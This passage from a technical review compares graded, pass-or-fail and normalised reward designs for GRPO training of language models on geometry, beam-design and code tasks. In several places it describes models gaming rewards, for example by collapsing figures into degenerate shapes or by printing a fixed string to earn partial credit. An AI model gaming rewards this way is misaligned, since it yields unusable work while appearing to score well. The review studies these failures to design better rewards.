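| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.04 | about 0 |

The exponential curve is steepest at a residual of zero, so the reward rises fastest as the last bit of the residual is removed. The Cauchy and sigmoid curves are nearly flat there, which suits a constraint that already has some slack. The Cauchy curve has the longest tail, so it still gives different rewards for residuals of 0.2 and 0.5, where the sigmoid has flattened out.

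On the power grid, an exponential with T = 0.1 gives the 49-megawatt answer 0.82, a 20-megawatt answer 0.002 and the 5-megawatt answer 0.0001, so it hardly distinguishes a bad answer from a very bad one. A practitioner should therefore collect the untrained model's residuals first and choose T so that typical ones score somewhere in the middle. If most residuals are ten times T, the graded score is close to pass-or-fail.

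In the first section's group of four failed beams, scoring one point per satisfied limit gave the same advantage, +1, to A, which sagged slightly too much, and C, which was heavily overweight. Each copy of D got −1. The mean exponential score with T = 0.1 is 0.83 for A, 0.68 for C and 0.34 for each copy of D, which makes the advantages +1.33, +0.60, −0.97 and −0.97. GRPO now reinforces A more than C because A came closer to meeting the limits.

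### One large violation among several small ones

A designer could instead add up the squared residuals and apply a single curve to the total. Geometry solvers minimise a total of this kind, so Cabral and colleagues consider it the first graded reward that a practitioner would try. Their version is

score = exp(−total squared error/10)

Suppose an answer's residuals on four constraints are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 8. With T = 0.1, the separate scores are 0.82, 0.61, 0.37 and practically 0, and their mean is 0.45. The last constraint contributes 64 of the total squared error of 64.01, so the single score is about 0.002.

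If the model halves the third residual from 0.1 to 0.05, the mean of the separate scores rises by 0.06, while the single score rises by about 0.000001.

Cabral and colleagues call this effect "Outlier Gradient Masking" and their remedy Saturating Additive Rewards. The remedy adds up one score per constraint. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 as the residual grows, so the model loses at most one constraint's share of the reward for violating that constraint, however badly.

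However, if the model halves the large residual instead, from 8 to 4, the single score rises from 0.002 to 0.20, while the mean of the separate scores does not measurably change. Bounded scores reward progress on nearly satisfied constraints but give almost no reward for progress on badly violated ones. Averaging a narrow curve with a wide one, such as T = 0.1 and T = 10, would reward both kinds of progress, but Cabral and colleagues did not test this.

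Two theorems support the idea. The first assumes that each residual is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. As the number of constraints grows, the share of possible answers whose reward exceeds a fixed threshold tends to 0 if the reward is based on the total error, and to 1 if it is the sum of bounded scores.

The second half of that theorem holds because a sum grows with the number of terms, but the reward that Cabral and colleagues recommend uses a mean, which does not. For random residuals between 0 and 8 and T = 0.1, the mean settles near 0.0125 as constraints are added, so the share of answers above a threshold of 0.1 tends to 0 for this reward too.

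The second theorem concerns the slope, or how much the reward changes when one residual changes slightly. The slope depends only on that residual when the reward is a sum of bounded scores, but on all the residuals when the reward is based on the total error. In the example, the slope at the third residual is 0.92 for the mean of separate scores and 0.00003 for the single score.

### Does the signal vanish under GRPO?

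Cabral and colleagues argue that a reward near zero eliminates the update, because the basic policy-gradient formula multiplies the update by the reward. GRPO multiplies the update by the advantage instead.

For example, three rollouts in a group of four might each have residuals of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 8, while the fourth has 0.05 in place of 0.1. Under the single score, the fourth rollout leads by about 0.000001. The standard deviation is similarly small, so dividing by it still gives full-sized advantages of +1.73 for the fourth rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. The mean of separate scores gives the same advantages. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training visual agents, has to avoid this rescaling within groups because it multiplies all of a group's advantages by a common factor. It scales advantages over the entire batch, since scaling each group separately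 would cancel that factor.

An experiment confirms that tiny rewards can affect training as much as large ones. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave language-model agents a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next while they attempted household tasks in a text environment. In groups where every attempt failed, the attempts differed mainly in this extra reward. Wang varied its weight from 0.01 to 0.1, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend. By the end of all three runs, the agents completed 1% of tasks or fewer. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the extra reward.

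The signal can still vanish in implementations that add a small constant to the standard deviation. The default constant in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* is 0.000001, which would cut the better rollout's advantage in the example from +1.73 to about +0.61. If the large residual were 12 instead of 8, the advantage would fall to about 0.0003. Cabral and colleagues do not state the constant they used.

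Other versions of the algorithm don't divide by the group's standard deviation at all:

- Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that switches the division off, so a difference of 0.000001 in reward stays a difference of 0.000001 in advantage.
- AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms* describes a default that uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group with tiny differences has little influence beside groups with large ones.
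- *TreeRPO* (2025) divides by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the group's mean reward, to avoid exaggerating small differences. In the example this would leave the better rollout with an advantage of about 0.0006.

In these versions, the masking argument applies much as Cabral and colleagues state it. But they trained with the version that divides by the group's standard deviation, so in their own experiment the argument holds only if there is an extremely large outlier.

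A more likely problem is that the outlier dominates the comparison. In the next group, rollouts 1 and 2 nearly satisfy three constraints, while rollouts 3 and 4 clearly miss all three. Rollout 4's largest violation is smaller than that of any other rollout.

| Rollout | Residuals | Mean of separate scores | Advantage | Single score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 8 | 0.448 | +0.87 | 0.0017 | −0.58 |
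| 2 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 8 | 0.508 | +1.12 | 0.0017 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 8 | 0.005 | −1.00 | 0.0015 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 0.005 | −1.00 | 0.187 | +1.73 |

With the single score, GRPO reinforces rollout 4 and discourages the other three equally, although two of them are close to satisfying most of the constraints. The update is no smaller than usual, but it contains information about only one constraint.

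*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result. When one reward in a group of G moves far from the rest, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) in size, the others approach 1/√(G − 1) with the opposite sign, and the differences among the others disappear. For a group of four, these limits are 1.73 and 0.58, as in the table. The theorem is about an extreme reward, not an extreme residual, and in the table the extreme reward belongs to the rollout with the smallest outlier.

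The same rescaling can make graded scores risky. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. A formula returns the same residual every time, but a finite-element result can shift with the mesh. If rollouts' scores differ by less than that shift, GRPO will reinforce noise.

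### The PyGeoX experiment

Cabral and colleagues tested their reward on a task with many correct answers. The model reads a description of a figure, such as a pentagon with a circle inside that touches every side, and writes a Python program that outputs the coordinates of every point and the radius of every circle. The program can use standard numerical libraries, including optimisers, but not PyGeoX. PyGeoX covers 35 types of object and 38 types of relationship, and returns one residual per constraint.

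A language model created the problems by expanding random combinations of objects and relationships into full descriptions. The researchers discarded any that the solver could not satisfy, which left about 100,000. Easy problems have about 8 constraints, medium ones 10 and hard ones 16. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 10,000 medium problems, using eight rollouts per problem. The hard problems in the evaluation therefore test whether the training carries over to figures with more constraints.

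The full reward is

reward = 6 × mean of exp(−r/0.1) + 4 if the answer is within tolerance − degeneracy penalty

A program that fails to return valid coordinates gets 0. The middle term is a completion bonus. Without it, an answer that satisfies 14 of 16 constraints earns most of the reward, and fixing the rest adds little. In one published near miss, the model had to draw a regular pentagon with one diagonal perpendicular to a diagonal of a square. The model identified in its reasoning that the two conditions conflicted in the orientation it had chosen, then moved one corner of the pentagon out of place. Turning the pentagon by 27 degrees would have satisfied both. The drawing was wrong but still received 4.71 out of 10.

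The last term is a penalty to discourage a form of reward gaming. A model can satisfy many geometric constraints by placing every point at the same position or every line on the same axis, which can reduce the residuals to zero but makes the figure useless. The penalty subtracts one point for each degenerate part, up to four points.

Under that cap, a degenerate figure that meets every constraint earns 6 + 4 − 4 = 6 points, while a non-degenerate figure that meets 14 of 16 constraints and badly misses the other two earns 5.25. Withholding the bonus from degenerate figures would make the non-degenerate figure score higher. Similarly, a beam with zero length meets any limit on stress, deflection and mass, so the verifier for an engineering task should rule out such designs with separate hard constraints.

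### Results for the five rewards

Cabral and colleagues compared the full reward with four others: the bounded scores alone, the squared-error score alone, a pass-or-fail reward, and the squared-error score with the same bonus and penalty. In supervised fine-tuning, they also used each reward to weight 15,666 solutions from a larger model. The table gives the share of problems solved. The "Wild" column covers 86 problems that the researchers adapted from a school geometry benchmark, with wording and constraint types absent from the training problems.

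| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Wild | Hard, after fine-tuning instead of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Bounded scores alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Squared error alone | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Pass-or-fail | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Bounded scores + bonus + penalty | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
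| Squared error + bonus + penalty | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Scoring each constraint separately did not help by itself. The model trained with GRPO on the bounded scores alone solved 9% of the hard problems, about half as many as the untrained model and a quarter as many as the model trained on the pass-or-fail reward. Degenerate figures cannot explain the drop, because they still count as solved if they meet the constraints.

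Reward clipping may have made this result worse. According to the appendix, the reward using bounded scores alone was a plain sum, and training clipped rewards at 10. If the code did both, the reward for a medium problem with 12 constraints would reach the cap before the model had met them all, and GRPO could not distinguish the best answers from one another.

The results also count against vanishing signals as the main explanation. If outliers made the squared-error reward's training signal vanish under GRPO, the bounded scores alone should have beaten the squared-error score alone, but the two differ by at most 0.01 on the three tiers of generated problems. The large gap on hard problems, 0.41 against 0.18, appears only when the bonus and the penalty are added to both rewards. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it.

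Fine-tuning fits the theory better, because there the reward directly multiplies each example's contribution and nothing rescales it. The gap between the two composite rewards was indeed wider, 0.32 against 0.04. But the versions without the bonus and penalty again solved about the same share of hard problems (0.23 and 0.22), though not of medium ones (0.55 and 0.26).

The two composites also treat small errors differently. If all 16 constraints of a hard problem are off by 0.1, the answer is far outside the tolerance, but the squared-error score is still 0.98. The model can therefore gain almost nothing by becoming more precise until it reaches the bonus. The mean of the bounded scores is 0.37, which leaves much more room for improvement. The better result may come from this greater sensitivity to small errors rather than from scoring the constraints separately. Averaging exp(−r²/10) over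 the constraints would have tested this, because it keeps the scores separate but, like the squared-error score, barely penalizes small errors.

To further support their theory, Cabral and colleagues computed the rewards of 3,893 answers that met some constraints but not all. The bounded scores placed 97% of them between 0.1 and 0.9, while the squared-error score placed 60% below 0.1 and 21% above 0.9. The squared-error scores therefore bunch at the extremes, but GRPO may still have had a signal to learn from, because it can separate rewards of 0.02 and 0.08 if they occur in the same group. The standard deviation of rewards within each group would have been a more direct measure of that signal.

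### How strong is the gain over pass-or-fail?

For a practitioner who already has a verifier, the most important comparison is between the full reward and the pass-or-fail reward, which needs no scales, curves or temperatures. On hard problems, the solve rate was 0.41 with the full reward and 0.35 with the pass-or-fail reward. The difference is six problems out of 100, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the two samples are treated as independent. Training with the full reward led to one fewer solved problem in each of the easy and medium tiers. Across all 386 test problems, the rounded rates correspond to about 210 solved with the full reward and 200 with the pass-or-fail reward.

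Cabral and colleagues trained once with each reward, using the same random seed, and sampled one answer per problem, so a second run could change the order. The leads on the Wild problems (0.66 against 0.59) and after fine-tuning (0.32 against 0.23 on hard problems) are in the same direction, which makes a real benefit more plausible. But the first is only about one standard error and the second about 1.4, so chance could explain either.

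Even if the six-problem lead reflects a real benefit, part or all of it could come from the degeneracy penalty rather than the constraint scores. The experiment has no version with only the bonus and the penalty, so it can't separate the two effects. When all eight rollouts fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO no training signal, but the penalty can still provide one if the rollouts have different numbers of degenerate parts.

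The solving rate may also understate the benefit because it ignores degeneracy. Some of the 35 successes from the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward could be collapsed figures, which that reward never discouraged. Counting only usable figures might widen the gap. The full reward also led to shorter answers, about 4,060 tokens on average compared with 5,260, so the model needs less compute to run even if the two solve the same number of problems.

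All of these results come from one base model. Cabral and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these models could not do the geometry, and neither solved more than 2% of the hard problems with any of the rewards, even with a finer score.

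## Combining the scores without rewarding near misses too much

Standard GRPO takes one number per rollout, so the constraint scores have to be combined first. Partial credit may be all the model can learn from until it finds a feasible answer, but it also rewards unusable answers. In the geometry experiment by Cabral and colleagues, separate scores improved results on hard problems only when combined with a completion bonus and a degeneracy penalty.

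### The rules applied to the same beams

Three beams from the cantilever example are enough to compare the rules. Beam A meets the stress and mass limits but exceeds the deflection limit by 7%, B meets every limit, and D meets only the mass limit.

In the table, m is the number of limits met out of n = 3. The value cᵢ is 1 if the beam meets limit i and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is the exponential score for that limit with T = 0.1. The weighted sum gives deflection a weight of 0.5 and the other limits 0.25 each.

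A feasible beam gets full marks on every constraint, so an infeasible one can outscore it only if the reward includes something besides the constraints. Suppose a low price earns up to one extra point. Beam A is lighter than beam B and therefore cheaper, so A earns 0.7 points and B earns 0.1.

The model might also get more reward by ignoring the hardest limit. Suppose it can either ignore deflection and always design beams like A, or try to meet all three limits, which produces B one time in five and D otherwise. Ignoring deflection gets more reward on average if A's reward is higher than the average reward from trying to meet all three limits.

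| Rule | Reward | A | B | D | A and B with price | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 1 if m = n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 and 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Plain fraction | m/n | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.37 and 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Weighted sum | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.20 and 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × s₃ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.20 and 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Squared fraction | (m/n)² | 0.44 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.14 and 1.10 | 0.29 |
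| Gate | m/n, with price counted only if m = n | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Completion bonus | m/n, plus 2 if m = n | 0.67 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.37 and 3.10 | 0.87 |
| Ranking by number met | m, with price only breaking ties | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 1.40 |

With the plain fraction, the weighted sum, the product and the squared fraction, the cheap infeasible beam outscores the feasible one. The problem grows with the number of constraints. Missing one limit of 16 lowers the score by only 0.06 under the plain fraction and 0.12 under the squared fraction, so even a small price reward can make up for it. The gate and the ranking prevent an infeasible design from outscoring a feasible one, and so does a bonus larger than the full range of the price reward. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, can use such a gate.

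Only pass-or-fail scoring and the completion bonus make trying to meet the deflection limit worth more than giving up on it. The gate ranks A and B correctly, but A still earns more than the average attempt. A weighted sum would work if deflection had more than two-thirds of the total weight, but the designer would have to know in advance which limit is hardest to meet.

Multiplying the scores, as some automated driving scores do with their safety terms, makes the reward depend on the size of the violation. Attempt A sags only slightly too far, so it keeps half of the reward. If it sagged more than about 16% too far, its reward would fall below 0.20 and other attempts would be worth more. Multiplication therefore discourages the model from ignoring a limit, but not from staying just outside it.

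The bonus has to be large enough. If giving up earns u, a failed attempt earns v and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the bonus must satisfy

bonus > (u − p − (1 − p) × v) ÷ p

For the beams, this gives a bonus of 1. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, the bonus would be 6. Cabral and colleagues added a bonus of 4 to constraint scores worth up to 6. That corresponds to 0.67 on this scale, which would be too small for the beams.

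### Why even a large bonus can fail

A completion bonus has no effect in a group where no rollout earns it. In a group of eight with four beams like A and four attempts, all the attempts fail 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Each A then has a reward of 0.67 and each failed attempt, like D, has 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. These would be the same if the partial credit were a thousandth of the bonus, because the division removes the scale of the rewards.

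In the other 59% of groups, a very large bonus gives the successful attempts high advantages. But averaged over all groups, the four attempts' advantages still add up to −0.58, so training favours giving up on deflection however large the bonus is. With groups of 16, half of them attempts, the total becomes +1.07. The designer can also switch off the division by the standard deviation, so that GRPO compares the average rewards directly and any bonus above 1 favours the attempts.

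*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. In the paper's simplest setup, training raises an answer's logit (the number that the language model converts into a probability) at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose near misses have a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.75, feasible answers have a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0.2. The average reward is then 0.37, and the logits of near misses rise about 180 times as fast as those of feasible answers.

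Giving near misses a low reward can therefore speed up learning. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, and GRPO's rescaling strengthens rare successes. But before training, a practitioner can check whether the model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones, which is the main risk factor.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which this happened. A simple policy, not a language model, filled in three branches of a program that had to print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The tests were the numbers from 1 to 60, and only 33 requires "FizzBuzz", so a program that ignores this case passes 59 of the 60 tests. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy whose reward was the fraction of tests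 passed got 98.07% of the tests right on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right.

A pass-or-fail reward did no better, and none of its five runs reached a 90% chance of complete success within 512,000 programs. Yamashita and colleagues' method, POLPO, reached 90% in all five runs after about 100,000 programs. In POLPO, one answer ranks above another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. This rule would still place beam A above D, but it would not rank A against the overweight beam C, because each meets a limit that the other misses.

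### Ranking feasible answers first

Engineers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select and modify the best designs in a population, have long faced the same problem. If they subtract a penalty for each violation from a design's score, they have to choose the size of the penalty, and infeasible designs win if it is too small. Kalyanmoy Deb's widely used rules, published in 2000, avoid this choice by comparing designs in pairs:

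- A feasible design beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible designs, the one with the better objective wins.
- Between two infeasible designs, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

These rules order the four beams B, A, C, D. GRPO needs numerical rewards, so a practitioner could convert the ranks to rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The near miss A then gets a positive advantage even though the group contains a feasible beam, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives it −0.58. An evolutionary algorithm can keep A in the population alongside B as a starting point for better designs, but a GRPO update makes the model more likely to produce beams like A.

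Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, use a related order for written instructions, with the number of constraints met coming first and the size of the violations second:

reward = (m + mean graded score of the violated constraints) ÷ n

The mean graded score is always below 1, so an answer that meets m of the n constraints gets a reward of at least m/n and less than (m + 1)/n. An answer that meets more constraints therefore always gets a higher reward, whatever the graded scores are.

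A plain average of graded scores has no such bound. Suppose one answer meets two of four constraints and scores 0.9 on each of the others, while a second answer meets three and scores 0 on the last. The plain average gives them 0.95 and 0.75, and ScopeIF's formula gives them 0.725 and 0.75. An engineer might prefer the plain average's ranking, which puts the first answer ahead. On the scale used for the beams, a score of 0.9 means exceeding a limit by about 1%, and two such violations may be easier to repair than one very large one.

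The bound also fixes the order of the rewards but not the distance between them. A design that meets 15 of 16 limits and scores 0.9 on the other earns 0.994, so becoming feasible adds only 0.006. If the reward also includes price, the formula still needs a gate or a bonus.

Wen and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on about 17,000 instructions, averaging 4.8 constraints each. A typical constraint sets the number of words in every title. The table shows results on 1,000 test instructions.

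| Reward | Feasibility rate, Qwen3-4B | Constraint satisfaction rate, Qwen3-4B | Feasibility rate, Qwen3-8B | Constraint satisfaction rate, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 40.6% | 7.2% | 43.8% |
| Pass-or-fail | 10.5% | 50.5% | 14.2% | 55.1% |
| Plain fraction | 12.8% | 55.2% | 17.7% | 61.9% |
| Plain average of graded scores | 14.1% | 58.6% | 16.0% | 62.2% |
| ScopeIF | 15.3% | 60.9% | 19.6% | 64.9% |

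On the larger model, replacing the plain fraction with an average of graded scores slightly raised the constraint satisfaction rate but lowered the feasibility rate, as expected if the reward favoured near misses. ScopeIF's formula raised both rates. Its feasibility rate was higher than that of the average of graded scores by about two standard errors on the larger model, but by less than one on the smaller. The average of graded scores did better than ScopeIF's formula on some measures from another benchmark.

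Checking errors may have hurt the pass-or-fail reward. A language model checked the constraints, writing small programs to help with counting, and agreed with human judges on 93.5% of them. If its errors are independent, it judges all the constraints in a five-constraint instruction correctly only about 71% of the time. One wrong verdict can flip a pass-or-fail reward, but it changes the fraction of constraints met by only 0.2.

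### Unit tests as constraints

Researchers have studied partial credit most thoroughly in code generation, where each unit test can stand for a constraint. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, and the fraction of tests passed is the obvious partial reward.

Li, Liu and colleagues compared that fraction with a pass-or-fail reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (May 2026). They trained three models on 3,521 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 768 updates, and kept all other settings the same. They repeated one comparison with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the share of 403 test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

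| Model and algorithm | One attempt, pass-or-fail | One attempt, fraction | 16 attempts, pass-or-fail | 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

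Training on the fraction led early in the first run, but the lead disappeared as training continued. With 16 attempts, pass-or-fail training was ahead by about two points in all four comparisons. In the first comparison, the model solved 15 problems only with pass-or-fail training and 8 only with training on the fraction, a difference that could be due to chance. The agreement across all four comparisons makes chance less likely, although they share the same test problems.

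Giving harder tests more weight didn't help (40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16). Rewarding the fraction of tests passed for the first third of the updates, then switching to a pass-or-fail reward, gave 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using pass-or-fail throughout.

The fraction did give GRPO more to compare. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different values. To find out why this didn't help, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no rollout passed every test. For each group, they applied one small update and measured whether it made a known correct program more likely. On average, the program's probability hardly changed, and different rollouts in the same group often pushed it in opposite directions.

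They then asked a language model to separate failed programs that a small fix could repair from those with an unsuitable approach. One of the unsuitable programs multiplied a table of numbers into one huge integer and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program for the same problem used the right method but failed every test because of a small mistake. GRPO would reinforce the unsuitable program and discourage the one that needed only a small fix.

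On 225 of the 392 problems (57%), at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct program had a negative one. This share fell to between 21.5% and 41.9% with other instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. A related measure varied less across judges and instructions. Among problems with both kinds of program, the best unsuitable program passed more tests than the best nearly correct one in 29–37% of cases.

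The test with a known correct program may understate progress, because an update could make a different correct program more likely. This would matter more in engineering design, where many designs can be feasible.

### When easy checks outnumber hard ones

Another problem with the fraction is that most tests are easy, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary*. On 53% of their training problems, Qwen3-8B could already pass more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time.

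In their example, a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. The first program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and the second passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. The first scores higher on the fraction of tests passed, 0.82 to 0.50, and it still scores higher if each hard test has about 4.5 times the weight of an easy one. Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, also divides each test's weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate. The first program then scores 0.14 and the second 0.41.

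Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to easy tests dominating the group's average reward. But tests that every rollout passes cancel out, as the voltage limits did on the power grid, so the bias must come from easy tests that some rollouts fail. In the example, if the tests are independent, the number of easy tests passed has a variance of 4.75 and the number of hard tests passed has a variance of 1.6. The imbalance is far greater if one mistake can break dozens of easy tests at once.

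They trained the model to solve a problem in up to four attempts, with test results after each one, and evaluated it on contest problems from the website Codeforces:

| Training signal | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass-or-fail, VeRPO's other settings | 34.7% |
| Fraction alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests and pass-or-fail | 40.4% |

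The fraction alone did worse than either version of pass-or-fail, in line with Li and colleagues' results. VeRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and restoring it reduced the best result from 40.4% to 38.1%. VeRPO's benefit was much smaller when the model had only one attempt in both training and testing, with an average lead of 1.3 points over ordinary GRPO across the benchmarks.

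The designer of an engineering verifier can avoid much of this bias without estimating any densities by merging checks they know belong together, such as the 25 stress checks on the segmented beam.

### Squared fractions and small partial rewards

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from partial credit. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with three rewards on programming problems and on prompts to repair or recheck its own earlier programs.

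| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 (167 problems) | LiveCodeBench v6 (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Pass-or-fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Fraction | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared fraction | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Their fraction counts only the tests that a program passes before its first failure. A program that fails the first of ten tests gets no reward, even if it passes the other nine, so the order of the tests matters. If a verifier checked the beams in this way and started with deflection, A would get no reward, and the model could no longer gain by ignoring the deflection limit.

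These results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, who used a different fraction and no repair prompts. They also sampled 16 rollouts per problem, while Fu and colleagues sampled 8. Smaller groups are less likely to contain a fully correct program, so partial credit can help more. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

The evidence for squaring is weaker than the evidence for partial credit. If a group contains only two different rewards, squaring them leaves the advantages unchanged. For fractions of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, squaring changes the advantages from −1.22, 0 and +1.22 to −1.15, −0.14 and +1.29, so it rewards the near miss only slightly less. The gain of about two points could easily be due to differences between training runs. In Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), *Agnostics*, three models trained with the same group size and temperature scored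 19.9%, 21.6% and 23.0% on one benchmark.

That study also shows how a model can exploit a small partial reward. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a less common programming language. In two runs, they gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without error but printed the wrong answer. The models learned to present a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On 105 held-out problems, these models solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained without the partial reward. On the larger benchmark, they solved 18.6% and 20.2%, a smaller drop, and run-to-run variation could account for much of it.

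Setting the reward at 0.2 instead of 1 gave little protection, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In engineering, a model could exploit credit for a readable file or a completed simulation in the same way.

### How far the comparison with code holds

Unit tests resemble engineering constraints in the ways that matter most for GRPO. A program checks them, one failure makes the answer unusable, and many may be near-duplicates.

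But unit tests all sample a single requirement, that the program works on every valid input, and a program with the wrong method can pass most of them by luck. Engineering constraints are usually separate requirements, so a beam that passes the stress check is strong enough even if it bends too much. Partial credit should therefore be more informative for separate requirements. The results on written instructions are consistent with this, since the plain fraction beat pass-or-fail scoring on both of Wen and colleagues' models.

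Engineering constraints also have residuals, which measure how far a design misses a limit. A thicker cross-section can fix a beam that sags 7% too far, but a program's wrong output rarely shows how close the program is to being correct. The code studies use pass rates instead of residuals, so they don't test graded scores.

However, engineering constraints can conflict, as stiffness and weight do in the beam, whereas a correct program passes all its tests at once. A model can raise its score on several engineering constraints by neglecting the one that conflicts with them, so neglecting the hardest constraint is probably a greater risk in engineering than in code.

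### Choosing a combination

The choice depends mainly on how often the model already produces feasible answers. Above a feasibility rate of about 8%, where half of all groups of eight carry a signal, pass-or-fail is the best starting point. It gives no credit for near misses and needs no weights. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it did at least as well as the fraction by the end of training in nearly every comparison.

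If feasible answers are rarer, the designer should add partial credit as follows:

1. Combine repeated checks of the same requirement into one score.
2. Put the number of requirements met first, and use graded scores only to separate answers that meet the same number.
3. Add a completion bonus, estimate its minimum size from the model's own answers, and leave out the division by the standard deviation or use larger groups.
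4. Count price and other preferences only for feasible answers.
5. Give no credit for checks that an empty or trivial answer would pass.

Once the feasibility rate rises above 8%, the designer can switch to pass-or-fail scoring. Until then, the designer should watch the pass rate of the hardest constraint. If it falls while the average reward rises, training is moving the model away from meeting that constraint. The designer should then increase the bonus, or check that constraint first and give no other credit unless the answer meets it.

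## Normalising each constraint's reward separately

The rules in the previous section all combine a rollout's constraint scores into one total, which GRPO then compares with the totals of the other rollouts. Separate normalisation instead standardises each constraint's scores before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, January 2026) proposed the version that later studies use for comparison.

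### What adding first loses

Liu and colleagues' example has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the first rollout meets neither constraint and the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1. If the second rollout instead meets both constraints, the totals are 0 and 2, and the mean and standard deviation are both 1. The advantages are still −1 and +1, although the second rollout meets twice as many constraints as before.

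| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Liu and colleagues give 0.71 and 1.41 in place of 1 and 2, because their formula for the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of rollouts.)

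With two rollouts, the methods differ only in the size of the update, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation would restore the same two-to-one ratio. With larger groups, the methods can also differ in which rollouts they favour. The next table shows the standardised pass-or-fail results for the original four beams.

| Beam | Stress | Deflection | Mass | Sum | GRPO's advantage from the total |
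|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 | +0.15 | 0 |
| B | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +2.15 | +1.41 |
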